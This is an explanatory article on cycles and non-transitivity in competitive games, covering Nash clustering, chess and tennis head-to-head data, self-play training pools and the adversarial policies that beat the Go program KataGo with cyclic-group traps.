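A variation on the proof also causes trouble for the hypothesis, because programs can send signals without playing worse moves. Suppose a program has two equally good moves at ten points in a game and uses each choice to send one bit. One could then write 1,024 programs that play perfectly, except that each resigns to the program before it in the cycle. All 1,024 would have excellent results against ordinary opponents and still form a cycle. The spinning top therefore can't describe every possible policy if strength means average results. It has to be a claim about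 the policies that people and training methods tend to produce, which experiments would have to test.

### Sorting policies into clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering to measure the width of the top. The method finds the equilibrium mixture of all the policies in a table and puts those with positive weight in the first cluster. It then removes them and repeats the process on the remaining policies to form each further cluster, until none are left. Large clusters indicate many policies that counter one another.

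The next table shows an example with six policies. Each cell gives the row policy's average points against the column policy, so +1 means the row policy wins every game and +0.5 means it wins three games in four.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 |
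| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A beats everyone, so the first equilibrium is A alone. Among the other five, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. An equal mixture of these three breaks even against each of them, wins 0.5 points a game from E and 1 point from F, so B, C and D form the second cluster. E beats F, so E is the third cluster and F is the fourth. The cluster sizes, from strongest to weakest, are 1, 3, 1 and 1.

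E beats D even though D is in a higher cluster. The method guarantees only that a cluster's mixture does not lose to the clusters below it, so a single member can still lose to a policy in a lower cluster. The clusters also don't reflect the size of a win. A would still be alone at the top if it beat the others 51% of the time, so a little noise in the results can move a policy from one cluster to another.

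### A thousand agents per game

Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 agents using search programs, which look ahead through possible moves and play better when they search more. For StarCraft II, they used the agents from AlphaStar's league.

In these games, the clusters were small among the weakest agents, largest in the middle and small again among the strongest. The researchers also ran the method on games where they did not expect this shape. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, the clusters kept growing as strength increased, so Nash clustering doesn't produce a spinning top from every payoff table.

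The sample of agents could still have produced much of the shape. A cluster's size is a count of sampled agents, so it depends on how many agents the researchers generated at each strength. If most of the agents are of middling strength, they are crowded together, and small irregularities in the results are enough to upset their order and widen the clusters. The comparison with Blotto does not settle this. Blotto players make a single choice, so search programs have nothing to look ahead to, and the contrast games therefore differed from the board games in how the agents were made as well as in their rules.

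The agents in each board game were also similar in design. Search programs that look further ahead increasingly agree on the best move, so the strong ones probably played alike. A specialist built to defeat one strong agent, like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, would have added cycles among the strongest agents, but a sample of ordinary search programs is unlikely to contain one.

The result for the strongest agents is less surprising on small boards. On a 3×3 Go board, a program can search to the end of the game, so the best agents can be perfect or close to it, and perfect policies are never part of a cycle. The full board is far too large for exhaustive search, and the strongest agents anyone can sample there may be far from perfect.

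AlphaStar is the only one of the nine at the scale of a game that professionals play, but its agents all came from a single training process, which removed cycles among the main agents and created them through the exploiters. The amount of cycling at each level of strength may therefore reflect DeepMind's league more than StarCraft II itself.

### A billion human games

Human players avoid some of these problems because they are not generated from a single program. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022) used more than a billion games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They measured cycles by Nash clustering and by counting groups of three that beat one another in a circle. Non-transitivity was greatest at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 and lower on either side, as the spinning top predicts.

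Most pairs of people have never played each other, so the researchers could not build a table of results between individuals. They sorted players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one policy. Each cell of their table holds the average result of games between players from two bands.

Averaging can hide cycles completely. If each band contains equal numbers of attackers, defenders and counter-attackers, and these three styles beat one another in a cycle, the cycle cancels out in the averages and the table shows only the differences in rating.

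Averaging can also produce false cycles. A band rated 10 points above another should score 51.4% against it. If no games are drawn, the weaker band will still be ahead after 100 games about a third of the time. When chance decides all three comparisons among three neighbouring bands, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. The number of cycles therefore depends partly on how many games each cell contains, which varies with rating.

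Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the cell with the score that Elo's formula predicts. They list this as a limitation because Lichess uses a different system, Glicko-2, which also accounts for how uncertain each rating is. A larger problem is that Elo's formula can never produce a cycle. If the empty cells were mostly at the extremes, where there are few players, the ends of the top would look narrow even if they weren't. Cells with only one or two games would make the ends look wider, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

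Another possible explanation for the peak's location is that Lichess gives new accounts a rating of 1500, so the bands near 1500 include newcomers of every strength whose ratings have not yet settled. Their results would make the middle of the table more irregular than the rest.

Sanjaya and colleagues also report that players find it harder to improve at ratings where non-transitivity is high. A player who fixes a weakness against one style might become vulnerable to another, and so remain at the same level. They cite forum posts by players stuck at around 1500 to 1600, but most players have ratings near that range, so most complaints would come from there anyway. They did not follow individuals as they improved, because chess sites do not usually publish that history, and they suggest doing so in future work.

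At the upper end, the finding agrees with Bertrand and colleagues, whose disc decomposition of games between players rated 2200 and above was transitive. Two of them, Czarnecki and Gidel, had also worked on the spinning-top paper.

*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same profile for xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the largest Nash clusters at middling ratings and smaller ones towards both ends. Its human data contain only a little over 10,000 games. Even with just 50 bands, that would be about eight games for each pair of bands, so noise is a much bigger concern than in the chess study.

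### How large a training pool has to be

The shape matters for training because a program that improves by playing its past versions has to get through the wide middle. Czarnecki and colleagues' guarantee of progress in layered games applies only if the pool of policies is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies, and if each new policy beats the whole pool and then replaces its oldest member.

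In the proof, a new policy can't come from below the pool's lowest layer, because it would lose to every member. If any member belongs to a higher layer, every new policy must come from at least that layer to beat it, and the lower members are eventually replaced. If the whole pool stays in one layer, each new policy differs from the members it beats, so the pool fills up with different policies until it holds the entire layer. The next new policy must beat them all, and since no policy beats itself, it must come from a higher layer.

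If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth sign, star, that beat the other three, self-play against only the latest version could keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors without ever trying star. If the next policy must instead beat a pool of two, such as rock and paper, it has to be star, because no other sign beats both. The guarantee requires a pool of three here, one more than necessary.

Sanjaya and colleagues simulated this kind of training on their chess tables and found that it needed a fairly large pool to converge, with a minimum size related to the amount of non-transitivity. Czarnecki and colleagues also found that pool size affected convergence in their sampled games.

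The guarantee has no practical use for a full-sized game. Cycles occur only within layers, so all 2^1000 policies in the Go cycle must be in the same layer, and a pool guaranteed to get past that layer would need at least 2^1000 members. AlphaStar's league had almost 900 saved players. Training works with such small pools presumably because learning programs never come near most of the policies a game allows.

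### Strength or similarity?

Strong players may rank neatly because they resemble one another rather than because they are strong. Cebra and Strang (2024) show in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* that groups of similar competitors approach a perfect ranking on average if results change smoothly with the competitors' traits.

To see why, describe each competitor by a list of numbers, such as its aggression and its patience. If competitors x and y are close together, the expected margin of x over y is approximately

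g·x − g·y,

where g lists how much each trait pays in that neighbourhood. This is a difference between two ratings, so it cannot produce a cycle. The cyclic part appears only in the next term of the approximation, which shrinks with the square of the distances between competitors. In a group half as spread out, the ratings' part is half as large and the cyclic part a quarter as large.

The argument does not hold where g is zero, as happens when the group surrounds an equilibrium and no trait gives an advantage any more. The three rock-paper-scissors players who each favour a sign 10% of the time are in this position, so their cycle remains however close together they are. Cebra and Strang give a way to predict how much of the cyclic part remains at such an equilibrium.

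Smoothness is also a strong assumption for board games, where changing one move can turn a win into a loss. But similarity among players would explain several of the findings above. AlphaStar's main agents descended from one another, deep search programs tend to agree, and chess masters study the same openings. If similarity keeps these players in order, an equally strong player with a different approach might not fit into the ranking. Cebra and Strang cite evidence for this from Go, where training for diversity as well as performance uncovered cycles.

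### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The recent studies described here pit versions of one program, or programs of similar strength, against each other, and none compares the number of cycles at different levels of play. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trained agents to control simulated bodies in several games and tested the final version of each against its earlier ones, with 1,000 matches per pair in each of three training runs. In a boxing game, the final version won over 80% of its matches against every earlier version. Across all the games, the final version won or drew more than 50% of its matches against every earlier version.

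The 50% threshold is weaker than it looks because it counts a draw as a success. An agent that won 10% of its games, drew 45% and lost 45% would pass with only 32.5% of the points. The comparison also involves only the final version, so it would not detect cycles among the earlier versions, where most cycles should occur according to the hypothesis.

*ShuttleArena* (2026) did compare earlier versions with one another, in simulated badminton. Its agents trained first against only their most recent versions, then against a broader selection weighted towards recent ones. The results depended on which styles met, with hints of non-transitivity. Each pairing played 200 rallies, giving a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so only fairly strong cycles could be told apart from chance.

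In *Who is a Better Player* (2025), language models played five board games in three complete round-robins. Every game except chess produced many loops, and in some cases the longest included nearly all the players. Chess also had the smallest differences in performance between models. Chance would produce long loops when each pair meets only a few times. If coin flips decided every pairing among ten players, a loop through all ten would exist about 96% of the time. The results fit a spinning top with a wide middle, but they also fit models of nearly equal strength playing too few games.

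### Strong play can be far from perfect play

The argument that cycles must weaken near the top depends on exploitability, while the experiments ranked agents by their results against one another. The two measures can disagree in either direction. For example, the rock-paper-scissors program RandBot was almost unbeatable but won almost nothing.

In Go the disagreement is extreme. A half-point komi rules out ties, so one colour wins if both sides play perfectly. Suppose a program always chooses the same move in the same position and has one mistake, in a position that its opponent can force when the program has the winning colour. An opponent who knows about the mistake wins by steering the game there, and with the colours reversed wins by playing perfectly. The program loses every game to this opponent, so its exploitability is 1, the same as that of a beginner who always plays the same way.

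A fixed Go program of this kind therefore has an exploitability of either 0 or 1, so training can't lower it gradually. The program may stop making a thousand mistakes, beat all its predecessors and still lose every game to the right opponent. Training makes the remaining mistakes harder to find, which could be enough to make cycles rare among players who aren't looking for those mistakes. Small boards can't show whether it also protects a program from an opponent who is looking for them. On the full board, superhuman Go programs had a mistake that amateurs could learn to exploit.

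## How can amateur-level play defeat superhuman Go programs?

Go programs misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop, and an opponent who knows this can set a trap. In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board. A group still on the board is called dead if its owner can no longer prevent its capture. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so capturing one large group can reverse a game that seemed to be over.

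KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations. Each step of this search is called a visit and usually adds one new position. At 1 visit per move, KataGo does no search and plays directly from the network's suggestions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated the strength of KataGo's June 2022 network in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). At 1 visit it plays like a weak professional, and beyond 128 visits it is better than any human. At 512 visits they rated it more than 600 points above the world's top player, for an expected score of about 97%. The estimate comes from a chain of comparisons between programs, so it assumes that results among strong players are transitive.

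### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo learned by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, only in games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

1. The adversary starts from random settings and learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A search that assumed good replies would reject any trap that a good player could avoid.
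3. The adversary first plays early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or to one with more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The attacker needs to be able to run KataGo's network but doesn't need to see the numbers inside it.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary still had stones scattered through KataGo's territory. Under the computer scoring rules in use, KataGo got no credit for the territory containing those stones, so it lost. Human players would have agreed that the stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules, but the human scoring is still a reasonable objection to the result. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the first adversary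 lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The second adversary, trained against the patched program, won by capturing stones, so the objection about scoring doesn't apply to it. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 14% of the researchers' estimate of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher total for KataGo and puts the adversary's share at 10%. The adversary needed about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but the later games took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so much in them.

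### The trap on the board

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits.

1. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passes 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary judgement this group is dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a loop.
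3. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the loop from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo does not defend.
4. Until move 189, a simple move would have saved the loop. After that the loop cannot escape, and its capture decides the game.

In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur could almost always avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the loop first.

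More search helps KataGo because it can then find the capture before it happens. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions that were each KataGo's last chance to win. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo preferred a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But the adversary also learned to set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in an earlier adversary's wins against less search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

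### Before and after KataGo's defensive training

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games began from positions with a cyclic attack under way. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary on networks from before and after the change, then trained it further against the newer ones.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
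| June 2022, with the passing patch | 1 | original | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| June 2022 | 4,096 | original | 973 of 1,000 |
| June 2022 | 1 million | original | 41 of 50 |
| June 2022 | 10 million | original | 36 of 50 |
| May 2023 | 1 | original | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023 | 1,600 | original | 0 of 400 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | retrained | 188 of 400 |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | retrained | 7 of 40 |

The result at 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Search on that scale takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so it isn't a practical defence.

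The defensive training worked against the original adversary. Retraining the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days restored part of the attack, and it won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the newer KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues stopped because of a conference deadline, and they roughly extrapolated that about 10,000 GPU-days would have brought the win rate above 90%. Retraining also lowered the adversary's win rate against the June 2022 network from 97% to 56%.

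### A triangle with a novice in it

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. To check the last of these, one of Wang and colleagues, a Go novice, played the cyclic adversary as Black and as White and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. During these games its search predicted the replies KataGo would make instead of a person's, which may have weakened it a little, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made much difference.

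Unlike in the 51% cycles discussed earlier, every matchup in this cycle is lopsided. A rating based on the adversary's games on KGS would give it almost no chance against KataGo with 4,096 visits, yet it won 97% of their games.

The triangle also limits the spinning-top hypothesis from the previous section. If Go divides into layers with cycles only inside them, KataGo, the adversary and the novice must all be in the same layer. The hypothesis can still hold for the policies that ordinary training produces, since the adversary is specialized against one opponent. But then the top player in a clear ranking of ordinary strong players may still lose to a specialist.

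Weaker versions of KataGo sometimes resisted the attack better. As the adversary trained, its win rate against one very early KataGo network fell, even as it came to dominate much stronger ones. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, examined the games and found that the early network, like human beginners, played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead. Some of these happened to save its large groups. Stronger networks avoid such moves because they are usually a waste.

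### People and other programs

Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that other people ran and the strongest program available there at the time. He also won after giving it a head start of three, five and then nine stones. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would be practically certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

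The adversary itself worked less well against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (4%) against ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its new opponent's. A person who understands the trap can adjust it to a different program, and other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

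Wu already knew about the weakness, but not about a reliable way to exploit it. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled testing several programs when the problem with loops first came up, around 2020 or 2021, and finding it in all of them. Groups that form loops are rare in normal play, so the weakness seemed to matter little. The adversary, however, could produce them in almost every game.

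### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a defence could hold against adversaries trained specifically to beat it. They examined three approaches.

(a) Wu's method was to train on cyclic positions, which KataGo had done for a year or more by the time of the tests. The share of self-play games that began from such positions had grown to a few tenths of a percent.

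(b) Starting from the June 2022 network, the researchers ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its training games played against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the updated network.

(c) *A different type of network.* KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer can combine information from distant points directly, and Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

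The next table shows how often the new cyclic adversaries won. The cost column compares the total computing used to create each adversary with the total used to create its target.

| Target | Cost of the adversary | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 59% | 42% |
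| Vision transformer | 467% | – | 78% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer had little training and the adversary's total includes the original adversary's 2,223 GPU-days. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 400 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer.

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rows for December 2023 and May 2024 don't show that KataGo's defences were getting worse. The nine-round version gained some protection. It beat all the earlier adversaries, and another new adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But the ninth adversary still won more than half its games at 4,096 visits.

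The protection also made the nine-round version somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the June 2022 network beat it 66% of the time. These results form a second triangle, this one only of programs. The June 2022 network beats the nine-round version, which beats the original adversary, which beats the June 2022 network.

Another adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network without using a loop. Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position on the board. The adversary set up positions where KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to take one back, but superko forbade the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, though it won less often against deeper search. Training the adversary took 6% of the compute used to train its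 target. Defences that cover only loops would therefore leave other weaknesses open.

### KataGo's defences since 2024

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, called KataGo's December 2023 defences "still incomplete" in *Beyond the Board*. Wu added positions from two of the new adversaries to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network in the table came three months later and is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested.

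In 2026 the KataGo project released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". That may help against the attack, since the trap ends in a fight between groups. But so far, ordinary playing strength has not reliably predicted resistance, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained fell to the same trap. Finding out how well the 2026 networks hold up would require training a new adversary against them, because results against an old adversary are little help in predicting results against the next.

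### Why the programs misjudge loops

Wu's explanation is that a network might judge whether a group is safe by passing a running count of liberties from stone to stone. This simple method works for groups with ends, but in a loop the count can travel all the way round and add the same liberties again, so the group appears to have many more than it does. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that such a method would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it. He was more than 70% confident that this, together with the scarcity of loops in the training games, was the main cause of the weakness.

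Experiments on KataGo's internals partly support the idea that it counts liberties twice when stones form a loop. Wang and colleagues took positions with a loop and changed a single stone, which broke the loop but left the best move and the fate of every group unchanged. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. A few components in the network's 26th layer (of about 40) reacted strongly to the change, and defensive training altered the same components. This shows that KataGo responds to the loop itself, but it doesn't prove that the network counts liberties twice, and the error may begin in an earlier layer.

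In the comment, Wu also partly blamed convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, which counts against that explanation, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

The better-supported part of Wu's explanation is that KataGo was trained on too few examples of loops. Loops are rare in self-play because a program gains nothing by creating them against a copy of itself. When Wu began adding them to the training games, KataGo's predictions in many such positions changed dramatically within two months. But more than a year of extra examples should have come closer to fixing the problem if a shortage were the only cause.

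KataGo seems to learn the examples without learning the general idea. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu lists some ways cyclic positions can differ. The loop can be large or small, the group inside it can be alive or dead, and the loop may or may not be racing to capture another group. There are an enormous number of combinations, and skill in ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well enough. Each adversary finds one or two combinations that work, and its training gives it little incentive to look for others, so defending against those leaves KataGo vulnerable to the rest. The nine-round experiment fits this account, because its adversaries differed mainly in the size and placement of the groups. Human players would treat these differences as variations of the same trap.

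Wu thinks the gift attack has a similar origin. The shape appears fairly often in normal games, where it is harmless and the superko rule almost never matters. He found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he switched versions of the rule.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that training only against an identical copy of itself makes a program less likely to explore unusual positions. Training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might produce loops and correct the errors early. Neither team tried this, so it is unknown whether a league would find such a weakness in Go.

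### How much the exploit counts against KataGo

The attack depends partly on the target staying unchanged, since KataGo's later networks stopped the original adversary almost completely. But Pelrine's wins show that an attacker doesn't always need long practice against the target, and every updated network that Tseng and colleagues tested lost to a new adversary. Updating may still work over time. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so a defender who continued for many more rounds might make the attack impractical. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness, but they did not test this.

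A human player would notice the trap, which is why the adversary does so badly on KGS. A human supervisor could notice it too, but would have to step in at the right moment. KataGo's own estimate of its winning chances stays near 99% until the loop is almost lost, so the supervisor could not rely on it for a warning. Supervision would work best with someone who follows the whole game and knows about loops.

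KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary games. The exploit doesn't change its results against opponents who play normally, and people who use KataGo to study openings have little to worry about. But those results are weaker support for the claim that KataGo would beat anyone who set out to defeat it. Such an opponent can choose the kind of game, and the best evidence is that a well-prepared human expert can beat KataGo with a nine-stone handicap.

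The evidence doesn't extend easily to chess. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they leave attacks on strong programs in other games to future work. Chess has no connected groups or liberties, so this trap cannot occur there. Deep search might also protect chess programs better, since it reduced the adversary's success in Go. Even an attacker who avoids losing at chess may only draw. Neither team attacked a chess program, so their results provide little evidence about whether chess programs have a different blind spot.

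## Do top human players and engines beat one another against the rating order?

The best-known cycle in chess involves three of the strongest players of the 1990s. In 1998 Alexei Shirov beat Vladimir Kramnik 5½–3½ in a match for the right to challenge the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Shirov's match with Kasparov found no sponsor, so Kramnik played Kasparov instead, in London in 2000, and won 8½–6½. Kasparov won more than a dozen classical games (games with long thinking times) against Shirov and never lost one.

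Kramnik's win went against the ratings. Kasparov was ranked first in the world at 2849 and Kramnik third at 2772. A 77-point rating lead gives an expected score of 61%, or about 9 points from the 15 games they played, but Kasparov scored 6½.

Two of the cycle's three links rest on very few games, though. Shirov won two games against Kramnik and drew seven, and Kramnik won two against Kasparov and drew thirteen. If each decisive game (one with a winner) were a coin flip, a given player would win two out of two a quarter of the time. Over their careers Kramnik and Kasparov played 49 classical games, of which Kramnik won five, Kasparov won four and 40 were drawn. Kramnik scored about evenly for years against a player who usually had the higher rating, which is weak evidence of a real match-up effect, but nine decisive games are too few to establish that he was the favourite.

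Openings are a likely source of such an effect. Kasparov had won two earlier games against Kramnik's Sicilian Defence. For the London match, Kramnik dropped it and relied on the Berlin Defence, which worked well. So the match-up depended on preparation that a player could change between matches.

Tennis has a similar triangle. Clegg and Cartlidge (2025), in *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*, report that over their careers Rafael Nadal won 24 of 40 matches against Roger Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Nikolay Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal. They attribute the triangle to playing style. Nadal's high-bouncing forehands troubled Federer's one-handed backhand. Davydenko hit the ball early and flat, which took away Nadal's spin. Federer broke up Davydenko's rhythm with variety and slice.

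The explanation is plausible, but one of the links is very weak. One player must win at least six of any 11 matches, so Davydenko's lead over Nadal is the smallest an 11-match record can show. Nadal's 24 wins in 40 matches against Federer are stronger evidence, but if the two had been equal, he would still have won at least that many about 13% of the time. The three career records also partly reflect court surface, since Davydenko beat Nadal mostly on hard courts, while Nadal won many of his matches against Federer on clay.

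### How often luck produces a cycle

Suppose three players each play the other two once, with no draws. The three games have eight possible sets of results, and in two of them every player wins once, which is a cycle. If the players are equally strong, all eight sets are equally likely, so luck alone produces a cycle one time in four.

A true order of strength only slightly lowers the chance that three players' results form a cycle. If each pair plays once, and A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 10.8%. The chance of the opposite cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 11.2%. The total is 22%, compared with 25% for three equal players.

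If win rates follow the Elo formula and three players are spaced 100 points apart, one game between each pair produces a cycle 20% of the time. This falls to 10% with 200-point gaps and under 2% with 400-point gaps.

Longer series also help if the players have a true order of strength. The table shows how often the overall winners of the three series form a cycle.

| Decisive games per pair | Three equal players | True win rates of 60%, 60% and 70% |
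|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 11 | 25% | 10% |
| 51 | 25% | 0.6% |

Playing more games doesn't make an apparent cycle less likely among equal players, because someone always finishes ahead, however narrowly. Showing that a cycle is real requires evidence that each of the three win rates is above 50%. The next table gives the approximate number of decisive games per pair needed for an 80% chance that all three pairings pass a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

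| True win rate of each player against the next | Decisive games needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 51% | 24,000 |
| 55% | 960 |
| 60% | 240 |
| 70% | 56 |
| 75% | 34 |

Few human rivalries last that long. No pair of tennis players in Clegg and Cartlidge's data met more than 28 times, so a cycle could stand out only if each player beat the next more than three times in four. Elite chess players would need even more games because many are drawn. At their actual rate of decisive games, Kasparov and Kramnik would have needed about 1,300 games to produce 240 decisive ones.

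Colour can also create cycles. White won eight of the nine decisive games between Kasparov and Kramnik. If White won at that rate in round-robins between three equal players, with no draws, 70% would end in a cycle when each player had White once. Only 10% would when one player had White twice and another had Black twice.

### Tests on professional players

Clegg and Cartlidge counted cycles in 40,166 matches from the top men's and women's tours between 2012 and 2025. Among groups of three players who had all met one another, 12.4% of the men's groups and 13.9% of the women's formed a cycle, which is no more than chance would produce. Two thirds of the pairs had met only once, and when each pair plays a single match, chance produces a cycle 20% of the time among players spaced 100 rating points apart and 10% of the time among players spaced 200 apart.

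A better test is whether a cycle helps to predict the next match. Clegg and Cartlidge looked at matches where one player led the previous meetings but the other was the favourite under Weighted Elo, a version of Elo that also counts the share of games won within a match. Of these matches, 98% involved players who belonged to at least one cycle. Knowing who led the previous meetings did not improve the forecast.

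Combining Weighted Elo with their own forecasting model, a neural network that takes in the whole web of past results, did lower the average squared error of the forecasts, from 0.2130 to 0.2113. But the forecasts also improved for matches between players who had no opponents in common, and so could not belong to any cycle together. They conclude that the network was not using individual cycles. The network also added nothing to the odds of the bookmaker Pinnacle, which had a lower error of 0.198.

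Tennis Abstract's *The Limited Value of Head-to-Head Records* reaches the same result with a cruder method. It covers men's tour matches since 1996 between players who had already met at least five times. When the official ranking and the head-to-head record favoured different players, the higher-ranked player won 56.5% of the time. Lower-ranked players who had won four of five earlier meetings won only 109 of 258 matches.

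The result was different when a player was unbeaten in seven or more matches against an opponent. In 78 such cases the unbeaten player was ranked lower, and he won the next match in two thirds of them. This is the best sign in these data that some players have a lasting advantage over particular opponents. However, the official ranking is a weak predictor to compare against, because it adds up a year's points without regard to surface or recent form.

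Changes in form explain some lopsided records. Before the 2004 Australian Open, Federer had won only two of nine matches against Lleyton Hewitt. He beat Hewitt there, and he won 15 of their last 16 matches before the 2014 Brisbane final. Their career record combines matches from Federer's early years with matches from his mature years, as if he had been the same player throughout.

*Head-to-Head Effects* (2019) estimated how far pairs of men's players who had met at least twice departed from the predictions of an Elo rating that tracks form and adjusts for surface. The departures had a standard deviation of 0.40 in log-odds, or about 70 rating points, which is enough to turn an even match into a 60–40 one.

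The largest effect in the sample was Stan Wawrinka's advantage over Tomas Berdych. Wawrinka won nine of their last ten matches, although Berdych had the higher surface-adjusted rating before each one, by at most 50 points. A player would win at least nine of ten matches against an equal opponent only about 1% of the time, but this was the most extreme of a great many pairs, which makes the run less surprising.

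The correction barely improved predictions of new matches. On 754 matches from 2018 and 2019 between players with more than three earlier meetings, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 66.7%. In the 21 matches where the correction changed the predicted winner, it was right 11 times and the plain rating 10 times. Either much of the 70 points is temporary form or luck, or the effects are real but the records are too short to estimate them well.

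In professional StarCraft II, by contrast, a model that allows cycles correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out games, against 71.3% for the Bradley-Terry model (Lee and Chen 2025, *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*). In men's tennis, Bradley-Terry was slightly better, at 65.8% against 65.2%. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft's choice of units leaves more room for counters, and that opponents quickly find and punish any weakness in a professional tennis player.

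Lee and Chen's StarCraft result is hard to interpret because their model ignores when each game took place. A player who improved over the years, or who did well under one balance patch, could appear to have a special advantage over the opponents they met at the time. When Tang and colleagues predicted each game from earlier ones, Elo did better on StarCraft than a rating that can represent cycles. Lee and Chen also estimate that 70% of groups of three players violate strong transitivity. But only 1.9% of pairs had ever met, so most of that estimate comes from the model's predictions for games nobody played, and a violation of strong transitivity need not be a cycle.

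In *Nontransitive Patterns in Long-Term Football Rivalries*, van Ours (2024) reports a cycle among the three leading Dutch football clubs. Over more than three decades, Feyenoord was more likely to beat PSV, PSV to beat Ajax, and Ajax to beat Feyenoord. Style can hardly be the whole explanation, because no club fields the same team for thirty years.

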